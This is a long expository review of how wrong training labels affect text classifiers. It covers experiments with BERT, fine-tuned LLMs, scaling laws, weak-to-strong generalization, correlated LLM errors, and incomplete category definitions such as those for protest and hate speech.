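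Networks learn from batches of examples. Rolnick and colleagues suggest that the random labels in a batch push the network in different directions and roughly cancel out, while the correct labels push it in the same direction. Their finding that larger batches made training more robust supports this explanation.

Their results also fit the square rule surprisingly well. To reach 90% on MNIST, a network needed 2,000 correct labels when each came with ten random ones, and 10,000 when each came with 50. The total number of labels therefore rose from 22,000 to 510,000, a factor of 23. The correct digit's lead over any other shrank from 1/11 to 1/51 of the labels, so under the rule the total should rise by a factor of 21.5.

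But these experiments kept the number of correct labels the same as the noise grew, whereas in a real project each wrong label usually replaces a correct one. Rolnick and colleagues found that losing correct examples did more harm than adding noisy ones, so their most striking results are weak evidence about a dataset of fixed size.

Zhu, Hedderich and colleagues (2022), in *Is BERT Robust to Label Noise?*, replaced 70% of the training labels in AG News with wrong ones, and BERT's accuracy fell by only about 10%. AG News has four categories, so 70% is still below the 75% limit. The correct category had 30% of the labels and each wrong one had 23%, and 108,000 stories were enough for BERT to learn the difference.

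BERT learned the general pattern first and then began to memorise individual wrong labels, after which its accuracy dropped sharply. Zhu and colleagues avoided this drop by ending training when accuracy on a separate validation set stopped improving. The validation set had noisy labels too, so this needs no extra annotation.

### Experiments with more realistic errors

BERT did much worse when the errors had a pattern. Zhu and colleagues also used news headlines in Hausa and Yorùbá that were labeled by automatic rules. One rule labels a text "Africa" if it mentions an African country or its capital, so a report on a Nigerian football match could get the wrong label. About 50% of the Hausa labels and 33% of the Yorùbá labels were wrong. In *Handling Realistic Label Noise in BERT Text Classification*, Agro and Aldarmaki repeated the experiment and found that accuracy fell from 83% to 47% on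 Hausa and from 76% to 65% on Yorùbá.

Zhu and colleagues looked for the reason in BERT's losses on the training texts. When the errors in AG News were random, the wrong labels had much higher losses, so loss separated them well from the correct ones (an AUC of 0.96). When the labels came from the automatic rules, the AUC was only 0.77 for Yorùbá and 0.65 for Hausa. BERT had apparently learned the rules' mistakes at about the same time as the correct labels, as one would expect if the mistakes follow from words in the text.

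However, the comparison exaggerates the difference between the two kinds of noise. AG News had more than 50 times as many training texts as the Hausa set. Even with 70% noise, it had about 32,000 correct labels, while the Hausa set had about 1,000. The small dataset probably caused some of the loss on Hausa, but the experiment does not show how much.

Zhu and colleagues tried four methods for handling noise, and none helped much. The best beat plain BERT by less than 4% with random errors and less than 1.5% with the automatic rules. One method was a version of loss correction for several categories. The researchers gave it the true error rates, which no real builder would have. The theory makes its failure less surprising. On IMDB, for example, they flipped positive and negative labels at the same rate, so the boundary had not moved and there was nothing to correct. With the automatic rules,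 the error rate depended on the text, which the method cannot handle. Loss correction should help most when errors are one-sided and occur at a steady rate, which neither case tests.

Agro and Aldarmaki also created noise from real disagreements, by replacing correct labels with ones that other annotators had given to the same item. The noise lowered accuracy much more on one of their two datasets than on the other. When BERT labelled words in tweets as nouns, verbs and so on, 10% noise lowered its accuracy from 91% to 82%, and 30% noise lowered it to 73%. When it judged how one sentence relates to another, 30% noise lowered its accuracy only from 85% to 82%.

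Agro and Aldarmaki suspect that the sentence pairs were so ambiguous that the "wrong" labels were often defensible. The amount of training data may be another reason, since there were 363,000 sentence pairs but fewer than 12,000 examples from the tweets. They didn't test random errors on the same data. A nine-point loss from 10% noise is larger than in most experiments with random errors, but the sentence pairs show that realistic noise doesn't always do that much harm. None of the remedies they tested worked consistently on both datasets. The best one on the African headlines, which trains only on examples where two classifiers agree, gained two to three points there but did slightly worse than plain BERT on the tweets.

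*Noise Learning for Text Classification* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2022) compares two patterns of label errors on the same questions from TREC, a dataset with six categories. In one version, the wrong labels were spread over the other five categories. In the other, each wrong label was the category listed after the correct one. The table gives test accuracy for co-teaching, a method in which two networks choose examples with probably correct labels for each other.

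| Wrong labels | Spread over all categories | All in one category |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.4% | 88.4% |
| 10% | 85.0% | 85.0% |
| 20% | 82.2% | 79.6% |
| 30% | 80.8% | 74.4% |
| 40% | 73.8% | 53.6% |
| 50% | 66.8% | 33.0% |
| 60% | 64.0% | 15.8% |

The pattern of errors has little effect when 10% of labels are wrong but a very large effect when 50% are, as the theory predicts. When 60% of a category's labels go to one other category, the wrong label is more common than the right one, so a classifier that learns the labels well will usually be wrong. When the 60% are spread evenly over five other categories, each wrong label gets only 12%, and the right one is still the most common at 40%.

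Five of the seven methods in the comparison fell below 30% accuracy at 60% concentrated noise. The other two, both versions of one technique, scored over 81%. This is hard to explain if they learned only from the noisy labels, since at that noise level the wrong label is more common than the correct one. They may have had other information, such as settings tuned against correct labels.

### Noisy rows or fewer clean ones

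Few datasets have 40% of their labels wrong, so smaller error rates matter more in practice. In *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need*, Khan and Misri measured the effect of such rates on the kind of classifier a company might use to sort customer messages. An LLM wrote 2,818 training messages and 1,065 test messages, each with a question, such as which of 12 topics the message concerns or how urgent it is, and a correct answer. The LLM then answered each question again without seeing the intended answer, and the researchers discarded messages on which the two answers differed.

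Khan and Misri changed some of the training labels, then fine-tuned an encoder based on ModernBERT-large, with 395 million parameters. In the "confusable" version, every wrong label was the one that models trained on the original labels most often confused with the right one. For example, a login problem might be relabeled as a password problem. They also trained a much simpler classifier, based on word and character frequencies, on the same labels.

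| Training labels changed | Encoder accuracy | Encoder's loss (points) | Simple classifier's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.9% | – | 85.9% |
| 10%, symmetric | 86.7% | 0.2 | 82.8% |
| 20%, symmetric | 83.5% | 3.4 | 79.1% |
| 40%, symmetric | 78.1% | 8.7 | 66.4% |
| 20%, confusable | 79.4% | 7.4 | 75.8% |

The small loss at 10% noise is uncertain and could be as large as 1.7 points. The difference between the two kinds of noise at 20% is much clearer, though it may be somewhat overstated because Khan and Misri used the test messages to work out which options the models confuse. They also can't tell whether the confusable errors did more harm because they were concentrated in one option or because that option resembled the right one. Liu and colleagues' results suggest that concentration alone is enough to do more harm at high noise rates, since their "next category on the list" was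 arbitrary. At 20%, though, concentration made little consistent difference in their experiments, so resemblance may matter too.

Wrong labels also made the encoder less confident. Its average confidence was 6.6 points higher than its accuracy with the original labels, but 24.3 points lower with 40% symmetric noise. Noise pulls the probabilities in the training data towards the middle, as in the formula for random errors, and the encoder learns these weaker probabilities. The examples that Khan and Misri used to adjust its confidence also contained wrong labels, which probably added to the effect. A company that sends messages to a person when the encoder's confidence is low would send far too many.

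Khan and Misri asked how many correctly labelled messages would give the same accuracy as the noisy ones. With 20% symmetric noise, the full set of 2,818 messages matched about 1,100 clean ones, or 39% as many. Half of the set, with the same noise, matched a clean set 34% of its size. Both figures are close to the 36% that the square rule gives for two categories, but the match is partly luck, because most of the questions had more than two options, for which the rule predicts a smaller loss. With 20% confusable noise, the full set matched only about 455 clean messages, or 16% as many.

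More data made up for some of the random errors. Doubling the noisy training set from 1,413 to 2,818 messages raised accuracy from 79.7% to 83.5%. But 1,413 correctly labeled messages gave about 85%, so labeling half as many messages correctly would have been better if it cost at most twice as much per message.

Wrong labels can be worse than no labels. Symmetric noise at 20% changed 548 labels and left 2,270 correct. A run on 2,108 clean messages scored 87.0%, so deleting the 548 mislabeled messages would probably have recovered all the lost accuracy, though finding them is difficult.

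The equivalent numbers of clean messages are rough estimates, because each noisy result comes from a single training run and the equivalents come from a curve fitted to a few points. The same LLM wrote the training and test messages, so real messages would probably be more varied and need more training examples. Khan and Misri point out that human annotators make errors that depend on the text, which neither of their noise patterns reproduces.

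Label errors do not seem to be the main problem in their own dataset. A different LLM disagreed with 3.5% of the test labels. If 3.5% of the training labels are also wrong, the noise experiments imply a loss of about 0.1 points for symmetric errors and 1.3 points for confusable ones. The disagreements leaned towards the confusable kind. In 16 of the 33 on multiple-choice questions, the second LLM chose the option that the encoder also tended to confuse with the right one. But even where the two LLMs agreed, the encoder was wrong 12.2% of the time.

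## Does a larger model overcome noisy labels?

A larger model cannot correct a gold label or resolve disagreements between careful annotators, but it might be less affected by wrong labels in the training set. It has more capacity to learn the true pattern, and its pretraining may make it less likely to learn labels that make no sense. These advantages help mainly against random errors. An LLM can also classify texts without training labels, using the codebook or a few examples in its prompt. This avoids every error in the training labels, but the model makes its own mistakes, and other models often make the same ones.

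### The error that size leaves in place

Researchers describe the benefit of size with scaling laws, formulas that they fit to the results of many training runs. The best-known one is

loss = E + A/Nᵃ + B/Dᵇ

N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), and D is the amount of training text. The other letters are constants. A larger model shrinks the second term and more data shrinks the third, but neither changes E.

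Hoffmann and colleagues estimated the constants in 2022 from more than 400 language models. In the version that Subramanyam and colleagues quote, A is 406.4, a is 0.34, and E, the loss that no model of any size would get below, is 1.69. With these values, going from one billion parameters to ten billion lowers the loss by 0.19. Going on to 100 billion, well beyond the models in the study, would lower it by another 0.09.

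*Learning Curve Theory* (Hutter, 2021) explains why such a floor exists. If the data contain noise, the loss cannot fall below the entropy of the data. For a text classifier, this is the entropy of the soft labels, which was 0.97 bits for the quoted slur that 60% of annotators would call hateful.

The formula describes how well a model predicts labels like the ones it learned from. If annotators miss 30% of hateful posts, a larger model may predict their labels more closely, including the omissions. Measured against correct labels, the model would then have an additional error that increasing N or D would not remove.

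Subramanyam and colleagues added data quality to the formula:

loss = E + A/Nᵃ + B/(Dᵇ × Q^γ)

Q is the share of training samples that are undamaged, and γ measures how sensitive the loss is to damage. The researchers trained small language models on translation and next-word prediction, with up to half of the samples damaged. In each damaged sample, they blanked out half of the words or replaced them with random ones. They estimated γ at about 0.17 for translation and 0.40 for next-word prediction. With their other constants, damaging half of the samples has the same effect as cutting the data by about 38% for translation and by about half for next-word prediction. The damaged samples therefore did little harm beyond taking the place of good ones.

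The paper concludes that better data can greatly reduce the model size a task requires. This follows from the formula, but the experiments did not test it because they used only one model size for each task. The formula also assumes that larger models are no better at coping with damaged data, since N and Q appear in separate terms. The damage was random and affected words, so the results may not apply to wrong category labels, especially when the errors mostly go in one direction.

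### Memorizing wrong labels

A larger network can also memorize more wrong labels. In *Investigating the Impact of Model Width and Density on Generalization*, Xue, Whitecross and Mirzasoleiman (2022) split the error into bias and variance. Bias is the error that remains after averaging the predictions of networks trained on many different datasets, and it falls as networks get wider. Variance is how much those predictions differ from one another. In their theoretical model, the part of the variance that comes from label noise grows with width and with the ratio of noise to training examples. When this ratio is high enough, a network of medium width has the lowest loss.

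Their experiments on images largely agree. On CIFAR-10 with 40% of the labels wrong, the loss rose again for the widest networks when the errors depended on the category, but not when they were symmetric. More data helped on MNIST with 60% noise, where the widest networks did worse than medium ones when trained on a twentieth of the data, but not when trained on half of it. Penalizing large weights, a standard way to limit memorization, made the widest networks' disadvantage more visible because it helped medium ones more. However, these comparisons use loss, and a network can have a higher loss without making more mistakes, for example if it is too confident in the ones it makes.

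In *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence*, Liu and Lu (2026) found that larger networks did better despite the noise. They trained small networks to add numbers on a 113-hour clock and replaced some of the training answers with random ones. Once the networks were big enough to memorize every answer, including the wrong ones, increasing their size further generally improved their accuracy on new sums, provided that training was well configured. Even with 80% of the answers wrong, the largest networks had learned the rule. Memorized errors reduced their accuracy, but it was nearly perfect when the researchers kept only the dominant repeating pattern in each neuron's weights.

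Addition has an exact rule that every correct example follows, but the posts that people find hateful share no rule that exact, so a larger classifier has less to recover. The wrong sums were also random, so a model could not learn a competing rule from them.

### Why early stopping works less well on real errors

Developers can limit memorization by stopping training early, as Zhu and colleagues did with BERT. Tänzer, Ruder and Rei (2021) found in *Memorisation versus Generalisation in Pre-trained Language Models* that BERT's performance stays level for several passes through the data, after it has learned the general patterns and before it memorizes the wrong labels. They tested this on entity recognition, the task of marking names of people, places and organizations in a text. With 30% random noise, performance in this middle phase was only 0.9% lower than with clean labels.

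The middle phase seems to come from pretraining rather than size, since a BERT with the same architecture but random starting weights did not have it. More capable models were not necessarily more robust to label noise. RoBERTa was more robust than DeBERTa, although DeBERTa scored higher on public benchmarks.

Real labelling errors leave less time to stop training before the model memorizes them. *NoiseBench* (Merdjanovska, Aynetdinov and Akbik, 2024) again tested entity recognition, using news sentences that experts, crowdworkers and automatic systems had each labelled. The researchers also made artificial versions with similar amounts of noise, in which the errors depended only on the correct category. Their encoder took a while to memorize the artificial errors but memorized the real ones immediately.

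The experts got 5.5% of the labels wrong, and training on their labels lowered the encoder's F1 from 94.0 to 89.8. Artificial noise of 5.9% lowered it only to 93.7. Across all six label sources, real errors lowered F1 by an average of 2.5 points more than artificial ones, though artificial errors lowered it more for labels from automatic rules.

Resistance to noise can also hurt rare categories, because a model trained on only ten examples of a category may not distinguish them from labeling errors. In Tänzer and colleagues' experiments, BERT needed about 25 examples of an entity type before it predicted that type at all, and about 100 to predict it with some accuracy.

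### Fine-tuned language models of different sizes

*Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) compares three language models on a text classification task. The researchers fine-tuned each model to judge whether a Yelp review was positive or negative, after flipping some of the training labels. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) reports these accuracies:

| Model | Parameters | No labels flipped | 20% | 30% | 40% |
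|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 124 million | 91.3% | 90.7% | 88.8% | 75.5% |
| Qwen2 | 0.5 billion | 94.4% | 90.7% | 81.6% | 57.7% |
| Llama-2 | 7 billion | 94.1% | 91.6% | 95.1% | 85.1% |

The largest model did best with 40% noise, but the middle one did far worse than the smallest, so size alone does not explain the results. The models come from different families, and the main comparison trained all of GPT-2's weights but only small added components in the other two. Llama-2 scored 3.5 points higher with 30% noise than with 20%, which suggests that individual results are unreliable. All three models were superseded long ago, so the table is weak evidence about current ones.

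A more capable model may even learn some mistakes faster. In *Sensitivity of Small Language Models to Fine-tuning Data Contamination*, Scaria, Kennedy and Subramani (2025) fine-tuned 23 models with 270 million to 4 billion parameters on questions and answers, some of which they had corrupted. They report that larger, more capable models were more likely to learn the wrong content.

Some of the spoiled answers came from other questions, while others deliberately contradicted what the question asked for. As the share of answers from other questions rose, the models' accuracy declined gradually from about 80%. With contradictory answers, it stayed at only about 25%. One plausible reason is that a model can learn to contradict questions consistently but can learn little from randomly chosen answers. However, the models were writing answers rather than choosing categories.

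### What prior knowledge can reject

Pretraining helps a great deal when wrong labels are random. In *An Effective Label Noise Model for DNN Text Classification* (2019), Jindal, Pressel and colleagues trained a network on SST-2, which contains sentences about films, without any language-model pretraining. Flipping 40% of the labels lowered its accuracy from 87% to 64%, and adding a layer that imitates the noise during training raised it to 77%. Zhu and colleagues gained much less from the same kind of layer with BERT, on other datasets, perhaps because pretraining had already made BERT robust to most of the noise.

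*How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need* gives a more informative comparison because it tests a pretrained encoder and a simple word-frequency classifier on the same messages and labels. Symmetric noise reduced the encoder's accuracy by at most about half as much as the simple classifier's.

The encoder's advantage was much smaller when the wrong labels resembled the right ones. With 20% confusable noise, its loss was only about a quarter smaller than the simple classifier's. These are single training runs, but the result makes sense. Knowledge of English helps a model more when a message about a forgotten password is mislabeled "billing" than when a message about a failed login is mislabeled "password problem".

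Prior knowledge can contain errors too. In *Understanding and Mitigating the Label Noise in Pre-training on Downstream Tasks*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2023) added wrong labels to the data used to pretrain image models. A noise rate of 5% slightly improved later performance on images like those in the new task's training set, but worsened it on different kinds of image. Language models learn mostly from unlabelled text, so they may not be affected in the same way. Still, a model pretrained on text containing many insults may have learned strong associations about which ones count as hateful, and these may differ from the codebook's definition.

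### Learning from a weaker model's labels

*Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns et al., 2023), a study from OpenAI, tested how well strong models' prior knowledge could compensate for wrong labels by training them on the labels of much weaker models. It compared the weak model's accuracy with the accuracy the strong model would reach with correct labels, and measured how much of that gap the strong model closed when trained on the weak model's labels. For example, if the two accuracies are 70% and 90%, a strong model that reaches 80% has closed half of the gap.

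On 22 text classification tasks, the largest students often closed more than half of the gap between their teacher's accuracy and the accuracy they reached when trained on correct labels. With a GPT-2-level teacher, GPT-4 closed nearly 80% of the gap when its training favored its own confident predictions over the teacher's labels. Larger students also agreed with fewer of the teacher's mistakes. Newer models have replaced these, but the experiment remains one of the clearest cases of a larger model overcoming bad labels.

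*NoiseBench* allows a similar calculation with labels from people, automatic systems and an LLM. The table compares the F1 of each set of training labels with the F1 of the encoder trained on them.

| Source of labels | F1 of the labels | F1 of the encoder |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 94.5 | 89.8 |
| Crowdworkers, if someone always picked out a correct answer | 84.7 | 86.7 |
| Crowdworkers, majority vote | 63.4 | 70.5 |
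| Matching with a knowledge base | 68.7 | 70.8 |
| Automatic rules | 59.6 | 65.9 |
| GPT-3.5 | 54.4 | 62.6 |

The encoder scored higher than the labels it was trained on in every case except the experts'. It scored 94.0 with clean labels, so in the other five cases it closed between 8% and 23% of the gap between its training labels' score and 94.0, well short of the best results from Burns and colleagues. These shares are approximate because the two columns were measured on different sentences.

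In the last row, the teacher, GPT-3.5, is presumably much larger than the student encoder, so a student can improve on its teacher's labels without being the larger model. Even a small model can average out some scattered labeling mistakes when it is trained on thousands of examples.

Theorists have since tried to explain when this happens. Xu, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition*, show that the expected gain depends on how much the student's predictions differ from the teacher's. They expect a gain when the student comes close to a kind of average over possible teachers, and a larger student can sometimes get closer. Averaging would remove mistakes that vary from teacher to teacher, but would presumably keep any that all such teachers share.

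In *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory*, Oliveira and Paquette (2026) find that the student's error can scale with the square of the teacher's in a simplified type of network. Halving the teacher's error would then cut the student's to a quarter of its previous value. But they also identify conditions where the improvement is smaller or absent, and the improvement depends on when training stops.

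*From Linear to Nonlinear* (Oh, Song and Yun, 2025) analyses networks in which it also matters when training stops. When data are plentiful, the student corrects the teacher's labels early in training, but further training can undo some of the gain. When data are scarce, the student fits the teacher's mistakes, which can be harmful or harmless depending on the amount of data.

More labels from a weak teacher model do not always help the student model trained on them. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) describes a regime in which the student beats its teacher only if the number of labelled examples falls within a certain range. In another regime, the student must be wide enough to beat its teacher, and more labels then help. Developers would need to know which regime applies before paying to generate more labels with a weak model.

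These are mathematical models, and none is a text classifier trained on human mistakes. *Trust Functions* (2026) notes that in practice students still perform worse than models trained on correct labels. When the texts differ from those the teacher knows, confidently wrong labels can ruin the student's training. The paper's remedy is to train a separate function to select which of the teacher's labels to trust, based on a model's internal activity rather than its stated confidence.

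Human labeling errors may be harder for a strong model to overcome than a weak model's errors. A weak model's errors often come from failing to understand the text, so they can conflict with what the strong model has already learned about English. Annotators who have misread the codebook usually understand the text well but apply the wrong rule consistently. A strong model can easily learn that rule, and it can't infer from its prior knowledge of English that the codebook required a different one.

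### Using a prompt instead of training labels

An LLM that works only from a prompt has not learned from the training set, so it cannot pick up that set's labeling errors, whether random or one-sided. Prompting is therefore the only one of these approaches that fully avoids consistent mistakes by the annotators. How much it helps depends on how accurately the LLM applies the codebook compared with the annotators.

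*NoiseBench* compares how experts, crowdworkers and GPT-3.5 labeled names in the same sentences. The noise was 5.5% in the experts' labels, 36.6% in the crowd's majority vote and 45.6% in GPT-3.5's labels. GPT-3.5's errors were mostly ordinary nouns marked as names, while the crowd's were mostly missed names. However, GPT-3.5 is several generations out of date and was given only one example, and marking the exact boundaries of names is harder than choosing one category for a whole text.

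Newer models do much better in comparisons with people, as in Nakamura and colleagues' political science tasks and the relabelled telephone clips of *TamilEOT*, so the LLM's last place in *NoiseBench* is a poor guide to current models. These comparisons do not update the whole *NoiseBench* ranking, because neither included both crowd workers and experts.

Prompting also forgoes anything the model could have learned from the training labels. In Valdes Gonzalez's comparison, the best encoder beat the prompted LLMs on AG News. Some of that lead may come from learning the categories better, and some may come from repeating the labellers' mistakes.

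Noisy labels can be better than no labels. Before fine-tuning, Khan and Misri's encoder answered 69.4% of the test questions correctly using the descriptions of the options. Fine-tuning on 143 of the original labels raised this to 74.3%, and fine-tuning on the full set with 40% symmetric noise raised it to 78.1%. A large LLM would probably start with higher accuracy, so the same labels might add little or even make it worse. Whether noisy labels help depends on the task. The simplest way to find out is to compare the model's accuracy with and without fine-tuning on a small test set with carefully checked labels.

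### Flipped labels in a prompt

Developers often add a few labelled examples to the prompt, and some of these labels may be wrong. Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Larger Language Models Do In-Context Learning Differently*, found that large models were more likely than small ones to follow wrong labels. They flipped the labels in the examples, so that a favourable review was labelled "negative" and an unfavourable one "positive". Large models followed the flipped labels, while small models mostly kept to the usual meanings of the words.

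Following the flipped labels was arguably the right response. If every example is flipped, the labels are consistent, and the simplest explanation is that the user has given the words new meanings. This ability is useful when a codebook defines "hateful" in an unusual way, but it may also lead a larger model to follow a misunderstanding that runs through all the examples. The finding is weaker evidence of how a model handles one wrong label among many correct ones.

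The original experiment used models that have since been superseded, such as PaLM and GPT-3, so its result may not carry over unchanged to current ones. Wei and colleagues also found that instruction tuning, in which developers train a model to follow instructions, strengthened models' reliance on the usual meanings of words more than their ability to learn new ones. Most current LLMs have had much more of this training, which might make them less likely to follow flipped labels. They are also much better at working out what a user wants, which could have the opposite effect. Scaria and colleagues found that larger models learned wrong content more readily, but through fine-tuning, so their study does not settle whether the original result still holds.

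Wrong labels on prompt examples are at least quick to fix. A prompt may contain 20 examples, and an expert can check them all in an afternoon.

### When different models make the same mistake

One safeguard against a prompted LLM's mistakes is to ask a second LLM and keep only the labels they agree on. Khan and Misri screened their training data similarly, but used the same LLM both times, and they point out that this cannot remove a mistake the model repeats.

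A second model is a better check, but how much better depends on how often both models are wrong on the same post. Suppose two LLMs sort posts into "hateful" and "not hateful", and each is right 90% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, they agree on 82% of posts and are both wrong on 1%, so about 1.2% of the agreed labels are wrong. If instead they are both wrong on 6% of posts, because both misread the same sarcasm, they agree more often, on 92% of posts, but 6.5% of the agreed labels are wrong.

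Real models' errors are far from independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim et al., 2025) compared more than 350 LLMs. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Models from the same company or with the same architecture tended to share more errors. Larger and more accurate models also had highly correlated errors, even across different companies and architectures. Many of these models have since been superseded, but if the pattern holds, replacing two small models with two large ones will reduce mistakes, and comparing the models' answers will catch a smaller share of those that remain.

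## What happens when category definitions leave cases open?

A larger model cannot settle how to label the quoted slur, because the definition of hate speech leaves that case open. Until somebody decides what the category should include, annotators and models will apply their own criteria. Their labels may agree, which makes the missing rule hard to notice.

### Conceptualization errors and scoring errors

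In *What is a protest anyway?* (2026), Halterman and Keith divide wrong labels by their cause. A scoring error occurs when the codebook is complete but the annotator misapplies it, such as when a tired annotator labels "This is hate speech and you know it" as hateful. A conceptualization error occurs when the codebook is incomplete, so that even an expert who follows it perfectly may give a label that the codebook's author did not want. Better annotators or models can reduce scoring errors, but conceptualization errors remain until somebody improves the definition.

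The main example is the category "protest", which four projects define differently. ACE is a programme for extracting information from text, ACLED is a widely used dataset on political violence and protest, CAMEO is a scheme for classifying political events, and the Crowd Counting Consortium records protests in the United States.

| | ACE | ACLED | CAMEO | Crowd Counting Consortium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
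| Violence by protesters | Included | Excluded | Included as a subclass | Included |
| Minimum size | "A large number" of people | Three people | None, by implication | None |
| Online protests | Probably excluded | Excluded | Not mentioned | Included |

A report that angry young people smashed shop windows could therefore count as a protest in one dataset and not in another. Neither label is wrong, because the projects have different purposes. Halterman and Keith imagine a political scientist who suspects that large, peaceful protests encourage others to vote against the government. This researcher needs to exclude riots, while somebody who measures unrest in general would probably include them.

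Human annotators often expose gaps in a category definition by asking questions, such as whether strikes count as protests or how many people must attend. An LLM given only the instruction "Classify as protest: yes/no" will return a plausible label for every article without asking anything. Halterman and Keith worry that this tempts researchers to skip the definition, and they cite published studies whose prompts contained little more than the category names.

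Their division assumes that each text has exactly one correct label under a given codebook, and they deliberately exclude subjective tasks and truly ambiguous texts. The assumption suits protests fairly well, but the boundary between hate speech and offensive language much less, because careful annotators can disagree there without either kind of error.

No codebook covers every case, so builders also need to know when one is complete enough. Halterman and Keith suggest two standards, though they concede that neither is fully satisfactory. The first is that experts in the field agree the codebook covers every aspect that matters. The second is that two experts who label texts independently, using only the codebook, agree almost perfectly. The second standard is easier to test, but it will miss any gap that both experts fill in the same way.

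### A simulation with a missing rule

Halterman and Keith used a simulation to show how an incomplete codebook affects research results. Each run uses 10,000 invented events, with no real texts and no real LLM. Peaceful protests raise an outcome, such as the opposition's share of the vote, by 1, and violent events lower it. The researcher wants to estimate the effect of peaceful protests.

The complete codebook excludes violent events. The incomplete one does not mention violence, so a simulated expert who follows it labels every violent event as a protest. The simulated LLM follows the same codebook as the expert but makes random errors, at rates from 20% down to zero. The researcher has expert labels for 1,000 of the events and uses them to correct the estimate for the LLM's errors.

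Over 250 runs with the complete codebook, the estimates centred on the true effect and became more precise as the LLM's error rate fell. With the incomplete codebook, they also became more precise but centred on the wrong value.

The usual checks would not reveal this problem. In the paper's settings, about 14% of events are peaceful protests and 5% are violent, so about a quarter of the events labeled "protests" under the incomplete codebook are violent. But the expert's labels contain the same mistake, so an LLM that made no scoring errors would have a measured accuracy of 100%. Two such experts would also agree perfectly, so the incomplete codebook would pass the agreement test.

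The size of the bias is less certain than its existence. According to the paper, a violent event lowers the outcome by 5. With a quarter of the "protests" violent, this would lower the estimated effect to about −0.5, yet the published chart shows only positive estimates. The same settings would raise the estimate under the complete codebook to about 1.3, because violent events would then count as non-protests and lower that group's average outcome. The simulation probably used a weaker effect of violence than the paper states.

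The main conclusion doesn't depend on these numbers. If the expert and the LLM both follow a codebook that omits a relevant rule, making the LLM more accurate only brings its labels closer to the expert's wrong ones. A real LLM might do better or worse than the simulated one, depending on whether it classifies riots as protests.

### What models do with a definition

A detailed codebook can help an LLM a great deal when the category names explain little. *When Better Codebooks Are Not Enough* (He, Brandt and colleagues, 2026) tested four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on sorting actions between political actors into 15 categories. The distinctions are subtle. The correct label is "threaten" when an activist announces a hunger strike, "protest" when the strike takes place, and "yield" when the activist ends it after negotiations.

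The models' average macro F1 was 0.457 when they were given only the category names. Short definitions raised it to 0.574, and adding examples and rules for borderline cases raised it to 0.633. When the researchers grouped the same predictions into two categories, "cooperation" and "conflict", the full codebook improved the score only from 0.893 to 0.914, because most people and most models can tell cooperation from conflict without a definition.

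The predicted labels also depended on the order of the entries in the detailed codebook, which should not matter. Reversing the order changed 21.2% of the labels, but accuracy hardly moved (from 61.9% to 62.5%), so a researcher who checked only accuracy would not notice the changes.

Studies disagree about whether models follow a definition that conflicts with a word's usual meaning. *Do LLMs Adhere to Label Definitions?* (2025) reports that models generally favor the explicit definition. *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?* (Mishra, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) found nearly the opposite after moving each definition to a different label, so that "rally" might come with the definition of a march. Across three political datasets, Mistral-7B chose the label that matched the moved definition for only 3% to 13% of texts, and the original label for 21% to 56%.

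In a smaller version of this test, a model with 70 billion parameters followed the moved definitions on 24.5% of texts in two of the datasets and on none in the third. Fine-tuning two smaller models on human labels made them more accurate with the original codebook, but it rarely increased how often they followed the moved definitions.

The test is artificial, since a sensible codebook would not use "rally" to mean a march. It also used fairly small or old models, and current LLMs may follow unusual definitions more closely. But it shows that a model can score well without applying the definition in its prompt when the label's usual meaning leads to the same answer.

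### How many mistakes a better prompt corrects

Casanova, Kocielnik and Alvarez (2026), in *On the Limits of LLM Adaptability*, measured how far instructions can change a model's labels. They tested nine models, with 7 billion to 671 billion parameters, on five datasets that define toxic or hateful language differently. Their plain-language summary, *The Hidden Assumptions Behind AI Labels* (2026), gives the example "you are awful at this". This may be toxic if the aim is to stop players in an online game from insulting each other, but it is not hate speech because it does not attack a protected group.

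Each model first labelled 1,000 texts per dataset given only the name of the task (zero-shot prompting). The researchers then added the dataset's own definition, four labelled examples or both. In other prompts, they supplied a definition from a different dataset.

The extra information corrected only 34.8% of the zero-shot errors. This figure apparently pools eight kinds of prompt, five of which contained a wrong definition, but the paper's other averages imply a similar rate for the right definition alone. Adding the right definition changed 11.3% of the labels and raised average accuracy from 80.3% to 82.0%. With two categories, every change either corrects a wrong label or makes a correct one wrong, so the definition must have corrected about 6.5 labels in every 100 and introduced about 4.8 new errors. Those 6.5 corrections are about a third of the original 19.7 errors per 100 labels.

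The models' most confident errors were the hardest to correct. New prompts corrected 51.8% of the errors with a stated confidence between 60% and 70%, but only 20.8% of those above 90%. Casanova and colleagues attribute this to the concept of toxicity that a model acquires in training. Wrong gold labels may be another reason, since Nahum and colleagues found that most of the labels that conflicted with confident LLM predictions were wrong. If a model kept a correct answer that conflicted with a wrong gold label, this experiment would count it as an uncorrected error.

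Larger models were not consistently easier to correct. New prompts fixed 44.2% of the errors made by Mistral-Small (24 billion parameters) and 38.1% of those made by DeepSeek-V3 (671 billion). For Llama-3.1, the rate was 37.5% with 8 billion parameters and 31.3% with 70 billion. This comparison probably favours weaker models, since a model that already labels the easy texts correctly makes errors only on the hard ones. Qwen-2.5-72B had the highest zero-shot accuracy and the lowest correction rate. Being easy to correct can also be a drawback, as one of the wrong definitions made 21% of Mistral-Small's correct labels incorrect.

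Wrong definitions did change how many texts the models flagged. Definitions that required an attack on a protected group made them flag 7 to 12 percentage points too few, and broad definitions made them flag up to 13 points too many. Their average confidence stayed between 85% and 91% with the wrong definitions, compared with 88% with the right one. A model's confidence seems to reflect how clearly a text fits the definition in the prompt, so a builder cannot use it to check whether that definition is the intended one.

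A quick check before labelling is to ask the model to explain what "toxic" means and compare its answer with the codebook. Across 54 combinations of model and dataset, models whose explanations were closer to the dataset's definition tended to be more accurate on that dataset (correlation of 0.41).

### Does the definition matter more than the model?

Casanova and colleagues report that the choice of definition changed accuracy by 17 points and the choice of model by only 5 on average. They conclude that careful definitions matter more than larger or more capable models. The two numbers are not comparable, however, so they don't directly support spending money on codebooks instead of model size.

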